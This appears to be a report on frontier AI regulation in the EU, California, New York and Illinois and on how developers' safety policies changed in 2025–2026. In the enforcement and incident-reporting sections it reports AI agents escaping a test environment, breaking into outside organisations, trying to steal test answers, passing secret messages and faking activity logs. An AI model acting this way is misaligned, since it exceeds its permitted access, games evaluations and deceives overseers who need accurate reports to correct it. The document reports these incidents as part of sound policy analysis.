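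This resembles the exemption for old coal plants, since models from before July 2025 can become the reference without having gone through the code's assessment. But old plants could keep polluting for decades, while a new frontier model will normally score too high to qualify for the lighter treatment. That treatment mostly helps companies release smaller or cheaper versions of what they already sell. The wording also seems to prevent a slow drift in which each model is compared with the last one, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it and so apparently cannot become the next reference.

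The exemption may still freeze the accepted level of risk. If a model from early 2025 would give an aspiring attacker some help, a new model can give about the same help without new outside scrutiny. The older model can no longer serve as the reference if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, and the company then has six months to find another reference or complete the missing steps.

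The Act also gives older models extra time. Those released before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). This delay should matter much less than the one for coal plants because developers often replace their leading models.

### Who can tighten the rules

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. It can also issue guidance between reviews. This process is much faster than amending the GDPR. The experts who chaired the drafting also wanted emergency updates that would take effect immediately in rare cases.

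However, a revised code binds only companies that agree to it. The Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office asks for much more than the leading companies already do, some may leave and try to prove compliance in other ways, which gives them bargaining power over the text. Non-signatories face closer scrutiny, so the AI Office's own bargaining power depends on how seriously companies take its enforcement. European standards bodies may eventually replace the code with a formal standard, and a company that met it would be legally presumed to comply.

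Member states have little power to set stricter rules than the Act's. Its opening text, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, bars them from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. One exception lets them protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. Member states probably can't regulate general-purpose models either, because the Act sets common rules for those models and makes the Commission responsible for enforcing them. A government might still argue that it can, since the passage mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the models inside them.

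The Act therefore comes close to capping what member states can require. France cannot lead with stricter rules, as California did for cars. Pressure for stricter rules has to come from the AI Office, the EU's legislators or outside Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes to them, and restrict or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Another regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to their models for testing and how the Commission must conduct cases that may end in a fine.

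The Commission is shorter of staff than of powers to enforce the Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs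 pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request will get a second, and can then be fined for not answering.

The most serious inquiry concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

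Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the requests in November. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it said it had asked the companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

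Constantin also reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Signatories to the code go further and promise to manage risks throughout a model's life. But if a court accepted the lawyers' reading, signatories' promises about testing would be largely voluntary. A company could then cut back on them without breaking the law while its strongest models are still in the laboratory.

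Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the first months would decide whether developers treated the code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture. The formal requests suggest that the AI Office means to enforce the code. Paper mills, however, responded to fines on their neighbours, and a request for documents is much milder than a fine.

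### Delays in the rest of the Act

These powers took effect on time, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Most of those rules were due in August 2026. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, will now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). The same amendments added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

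The delay gives standards bodies and national regulators time to catch up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcement. But the delay also shows that the EU can relax its AI rules before companies have had to follow them. Companies that have not yet spent money on compliance have good reason to ask for more time, unlike carmakers that already fit catalytic converters.

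### Predictions of a Brussels effect

Before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would apply some of its requirements outside Europe, especially for medical devices, legal technology and some software for managing workers. They expected this less for products that already differ by region, such as credit scoring. Their main reason was the cost of keeping two versions. If compliance means changing a basic feature early in development, a company that complies only in Europe has to maintain separate products from then on.

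Engler (2022), in *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect*, thought European officials were expecting too much. He agreed that AI in products sold worldwide and on large international platforms would probably follow European rules. But he noted that companies build or adapt many high-risk systems for one country or customer, and could leave the ones used outside Europe unchanged. The two forecasts differ mostly in how common such cases will be.

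The Act borrows its method of technical standards and compliance checks from product safety law. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) considered this method a poor way to protect fundamental rights. They worried that countries that copied the Act could end up with the checks but without the wider European rights law that surrounds them.

Because of the postponement, nobody can yet judge the forecasts about how companies will behave in high-risk uses, but governments have begun to copy the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. This supports Siegmann and Anderljung's view that other governments would borrow from the Act, though one law isn't enough to judge whether Almada and Radu's fears are justified. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought China was more likely than the United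 States to copy the EU. So far the closest parallels to the code are American state laws, but those draw on the same company frameworks as the code, so the resemblance is weak evidence of European influence.

Siegmann and Anderljung were more tentative about general-purpose models. The original proposal had no special rules for these models, but they thought that developers might still meet European requirements everywhere. They also thought that legislators might add special rules later, and legislators did. Whether developers now apply those rules everywhere depends on the duty. A company that tests a model for the AI Office learns about the same model that it sells in America. Protecting a model against theft also covers every customer, since a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever the thief takes it. But a company need not send its AI Office reports to any other government, and it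 could switch off a filter outside Europe.

Companies can also keep a model out of Europe. In its licence for the Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, Meta withheld the image-processing versions from people and companies based in the EU. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about eleven weeks later. Both decisions came before the general-purpose rules applied, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about using personal data for training. The two cases show that a company can divide its market by country without training a second model.

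The Commission spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a spokesman said it would use its new powers from August if necessary. OpenAI meanwhile granted the Commission access to a new model of its own, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The dispute over Mythos was about whether officials could examine its cybersecurity risks, so it doesn't show whether the Act made Anthropic treat European customers differently.

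The strongest evidence that the code's influence spreads de facto beyond Europe would be a company that changed its safety practice worldwide because of it. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but several already had company-wide frameworks, so much of their compliance outside Europe might have happened without it. A better test would be whether signatories still give outside evaluators the time and access the code requires when a competitor is about to overtake them.

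## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. Like the EU's code of practice, the three laws rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, but they give officials much less power to challenge a framework's contents. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills, but California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and New York's governor insisted on rewriting the other before it took effect.

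### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. It would also have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to Mission Local. If a violation caused harm, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill covered models that cost more than \$100 million to train, so the maximum fine would have been at least \$10 million.

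Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill addressed "hypothetical" concerns. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Other critics feared that the size threshold would become obsolete and might cover routine models while missing smaller ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

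After the veto, state legislators turned from liability to transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the computing threshold, written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on risky releases, the audits and the kill switch.

SB 53 became milder in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have set the revenue threshold for a "large developer" at \$100 million and required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. The enacted law sets the threshold at \$500 million and does not require the shutdown disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI and several business groups opposed it, and the governor's office helped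 shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

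- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include deciding when a model's abilities become dangerous, reducing the risk, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of using its models internally. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But each developer must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue for up to \$1 million per violation if it doesn't.

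The developers that promise the most take on the greatest legal risk. Suppose a company promises to give outside biologists four weeks to test every new model. If a competitor releases a stronger model and the company hurries its own out after one week of testing, it has broken the law. The same release would have been legal if the company had changed its framework to promise one week. It would only have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the statute sets no test for whether the justification is good. A rival that never promised outside testing would not have broken the law by skipping it.

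The duty still has some force, because a company that abandons a published commitment must now announce the change or risk a penalty. Before 2026, a company that did so quietly risked little more than embarrassment. Companies also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Employees who manage these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

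The \$1 million fine is small, though, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent or more. Public attention and the fear of a lawsuit probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

SB 53's findings call published frameworks "an industry best practice" among the major developers, which confirms that the law's minimum was close to existing practice. The law encourages companies to disclose more than it requires.

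Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's text supports this only in part. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers, not what those companies must do. Any change would also need a new vote of the legislature.

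The law also caps local regulation in California by barring cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York starts higher and comes down

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Developers would also have had to review their safety plans every year and report incidents within 72 hours. IAPP gives the maximum penalties as \$10 million for a first offence and \$30 million for later ones.

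A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it later. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State New York (2025) described Hochul's proposal as a "complete rewrite", but legislative leaders won some changes to it. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Enforcement begins on January 1, 2027.

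New York's final act does not bar risky releases, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original ones. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that it "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. That slightly understates the compromise, because the act keeps the 72-hour deadline, allows fines of up to \$3 million for repeat violations and requires large developers to register with the state.

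### Illinois adds outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It otherwise follows the California and New York laws, and it reserves AI regulation to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Chicago therefore cannot pass its own AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act, according to the Daily Herald.

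From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with other material the auditor reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive passages removed.

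An audit would help catch the company in the earlier example, which promised four weeks of testing and allowed only one. Without an audit, the attorney general would have to learn about the shortened test from an employee or a journalist. But if a company promised one day of testing and did exactly that, an auditor would have to report that it complied. Because audits make promises harder to break without requiring stronger ones, they could encourage companies to promise less or use vaguer words.

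Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Accountants often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the AI companies.

Lawyers also read the starting dates differently. Latham & Watkins says the duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, along with the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of the act applies from January 1, 2027. This makes little practical difference, because California already requires a framework and New York will from 2027.

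### The three laws compared

The last column of the table judges whether each later law went beyond California's, copied it or fell short of an earlier bill.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Same | Same | Copies |
| Large developer | Revenue above \$500 million | Same | Same | Copies |
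| Safety framework | Company writes, publishes and follows it | Same | Same | Copies |
| Bar on unreasonably risky releases | None | None | None | Step down from SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | New York steps up, Illinois copies New York |
| Deadline if someone's life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Copies |
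| Maximum penalty | \$1 million | \$1 million, then \$3 million for repeats | Same as New York | New York steps up, Illinois copies New York |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year | Both step up |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Illinois steps up |

The New York and Illinois laws match or exceed California's on every point. Their additions rarely conflict, as with the states' breach notification laws. An Illinois audit examines the same framework the company publishes for California, so the audit benefits people in every state. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments before the Illinois audits begin.

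Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The states that moved to adopt California's greenhouse gas limits held about the same share of the car market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but in October 2026 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* named only the first three states as having enacted such a law.

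### An incident that nobody had to report

Ten days after Pritzker signed the Illinois act, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that OpenAI later traced to its own agents. About 700 of them took part in the attack, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. On August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under that law.

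*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

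When they wrote in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case that the agents were deceptive much stronger than when the state official spoke. OpenAI could still argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

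Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because that bill did not require deception. It could have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, but only if the incident increased the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI could have disputed too.

This episode shows a drawback of copying another state's law. New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline but adopted its definition of an incident, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect, and each legislature will have to close it separately. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency the power to adjust the reporting rules, since lawmakers cannot predict which incidents will matter. They also warn that a report under the current laws needs to contain little more than a date and a short description.

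Outsiders learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let researchers study it. The researchers agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to judge how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

Enforcement has hardly begun, with no known fines under SB 53 as of early December. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework (Fortune, 2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

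### California returns to the subject

In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois acts, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, jointly called on developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The three evidently did not think the laws they had just passed were enough.

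Newsom signed two auditing bills on September 9. One sets criteria for organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with California law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Both bills regulate auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the bills "audit requirements". SB 53 still does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

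The Assure Act, a California bill reported on December 7, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Outside audits were one of the main provisions of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

### Does a weak first law help or hinder a stronger one?

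CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The history of the state bills helps explain why legislators settled on this approach. SB 53 stayed close to what leading companies already did, and it became law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required much more, and governors rejected their strictest provisions.

Supporters of the modest approach think it suits a technology that nobody understands well yet. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early may entrench poor policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to help with this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, which makes it a "critical first step". Some contributors to *Trust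 but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not detached observers.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this argument, because a law that exists to gather evidence did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. Singer and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even if it did, ARI's objection to SB 53 as a national standard would remain, because the law would still not require any particular level of safety.

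Advocates of stronger AI rules have debated on AI safety forums whether to support weak ones. Some fear that legislators will consider the problem solved and move on, and that companies will point to the existing law whenever someone proposes a better one. Others answer that even a weak law provides much of what a stronger one needs, including settled definitions, officials who know the subject and reports that reveal what is missing. Companies that have already paid to comply may have less reason to fight the next step.

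New York offers the best evidence for the view that minimum rules act as a cap. Once California had passed SB 53, a milder law than New York's RAISE Act, Governor Hochul could propose its text as a replacement. Virginia's privacy law similarly gave other states an alternative to California's. But California's Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, when no state had a milder law to offer instead, so Hochul might well have weakened the RAISE Act anyway. SB 53 probably influenced the wording of the compromise more than the decision to seek one.

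Politicians can also use a weak law as a defence. After the attack, when Mission Local asked Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, the office replied that the question left out SB 53.

Optimists can cite Illinois, where legislators took the existing template and added an audit that neither of the other states required. They passed the bill in May, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack could not have prompted it. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic helped, and growing concern about what the newest models could do may have helped too.

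California's moves since August are weaker evidence, because the attack would have pressured legislators with or without SB 53. Still, the law gave OpenAI and the legislature a text to amend, which is quicker than starting over. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. On that view, the weak law delayed stronger rules but didn't prevent them.

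Most of the additions that passed had the support of at least one leading developer, even when others in the industry objected. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which OpenAI opposed, and OpenAI backed the auditing laws, which the software trade group opposed. No state has yet enacted the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the only provision in any of these bills that would have limited the risk itself.

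## How AI developers' safety policies changed as the laws took effect

On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 made large developers legally answerable for their own safety promises but let them decide what to promise. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Comparing developers' policies from 2025 and 2026 is the most direct way to find out whether any did. Anthropic's policies are the best documented. The company published the first policy of this kind in 2023 and gave up the policy's central commitment less than two months after the law took effect.

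### Anthropic's policy before the law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had adequate safeguards. The policy set conditions in advance. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) before releasing it. These included stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters to block requests about such weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

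Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders got them to cooperate. If Karnofsky is right, a voluntary promise improved practice before any law required it.

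But Anthropic was already loosening some details. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because three months had left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state.

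The promise to pause also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections.

### A second document for regulators

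On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than using its existing policy. The framework sorts models into tiers by how much they could contribute to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to sabotage or loss of human control. It also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said the older policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it goes beyond the law or differs from it.

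The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore holds Anthropic only to vague promises, because the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it "to be easy to pass". That would be a serious weakness in the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

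If Anthropic had used its voluntary policy as its SB 53 framework, the law would have constrained it only slightly more. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic published both when it rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, so it probably could have made the same changes legally. Keeping the two documents separate matters more between revisions, because if Anthropic quietly broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53.

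The compliance framework also covers more subjects than the voluntary policy. The February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had listed only as a subject under assessment. The compliance framework still covers all of these, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires. By July 2026 it also covered harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic (2026). SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, but the EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider it, so Anthropic probably added it because of the code. In the range of subjects covered, at least, the law seems to have held Anthropic to a minimum that its voluntary policy then fell below.

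### The end of the pause commitment

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

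Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The table compares the old version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards are not ready | Implied duty to pause, unless competitors go ahead without them | No general duty to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
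| Security against government hackers | Company commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Thresholds for automating AI research | Doing an entry-level researcher's work, then dramatically speeding up progress | Fitting two years of AI progress into one |
| Published risk assessment | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
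| A competitor has a better safeguard | No general promise to match it | "Significant effort" to match it if the cost is similar |

Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and to grade itself publicly against them. It said these goals were not firm commitments.

Anthropic's new policy still requires it to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could do or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The policy doesn't require a delay in the most likely situation, where some competitors are careful and others aren't.

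The promise to match competitors is weaker. If a rival found a cheap way to detect employees copying model weights, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to do equally well, but it could keep releasing models in the meantime. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others didn't follow, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

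Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other developer gave a structured explanation of why it had decided to go ahead, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard it already used. Their main worry was that competitors would weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

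Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky partly accepts this, saying the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause, although the policy had always allowed revisions.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records some changes that tightened the policy and others that loosened it. The company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

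Karnofsky expected the Risk Reports to be more candid than the old assessments, because a worrying conclusion would no longer trigger a pause. The early evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, that announcement could have forced it to slow down. But METR, which had access to the company's internal data, said the same month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much research was speeding up.

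### Competition or the law?

Anthropic attributes the February change mainly to competition. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A spokeswoman told TIME that the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). She denied that the change was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

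Karnofsky gives a somewhat different explanation, saying the change was primarily meant to correct a badly designed policy. The next level of safeguards would have required protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He says this put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't believe the pressure led it to make unreasonable decisions.

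Karnofsky's account is fairly credible on this point, even though a company has reason to describe a retreat as better design, because he admits that commercial consequences were putting pressure on the company's safety judgements. He also describes how, even without a regulator, a company's promise to stop selling once it finds a danger can give it a reason not to find one.

The timing suggests that SB 53 did not cause the retreat. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began well before Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Anthropic never mentioned the legal risk of keeping a strict policy when it explained the change. The law may still have made the change easier, because Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the document it had prepared for regulators.

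Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly to discourage companies from abandoning their safety commitments, and in December 2025 it said the law ensured that these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned one of its own. This supports a narrow version of its claim, that the law makes companies announce when they abandon a commitment but doesn't stop them from doing so.

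SB 53 is more likely to have caused the split between voluntary and legal documents. According to TensorFeed, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework, and each major developer now has a similar pair. The law may also have contributed to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents broadly resemble what developers must send to California every quarter and what the EU code requires. Anthropic already had to do much of that work, so publishing the reports took less extra work.

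Karnofsky also describes how voluntary practice could raise the legal minimum over time. In his experience, policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do, so he hopes more safety measures will become law as companies show that the measures don't slow them down. CSIS found the same pattern in the state bills. But this process favours measures that place little burden on companies. It gives legislators no tested example of a company halting development, which is the most burdensome safeguard and may be the most important one in an emergency.

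If laws follow practice in this way, weakening a voluntary promise can also weaken a future law. Karnofsky thinks it could instead lead to a stronger law, because regulators may conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic partly did so in June 2026 with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases.

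### Disputed releases

Other developers kept their policies but disagreed with critics about what those policies required. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it classified the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

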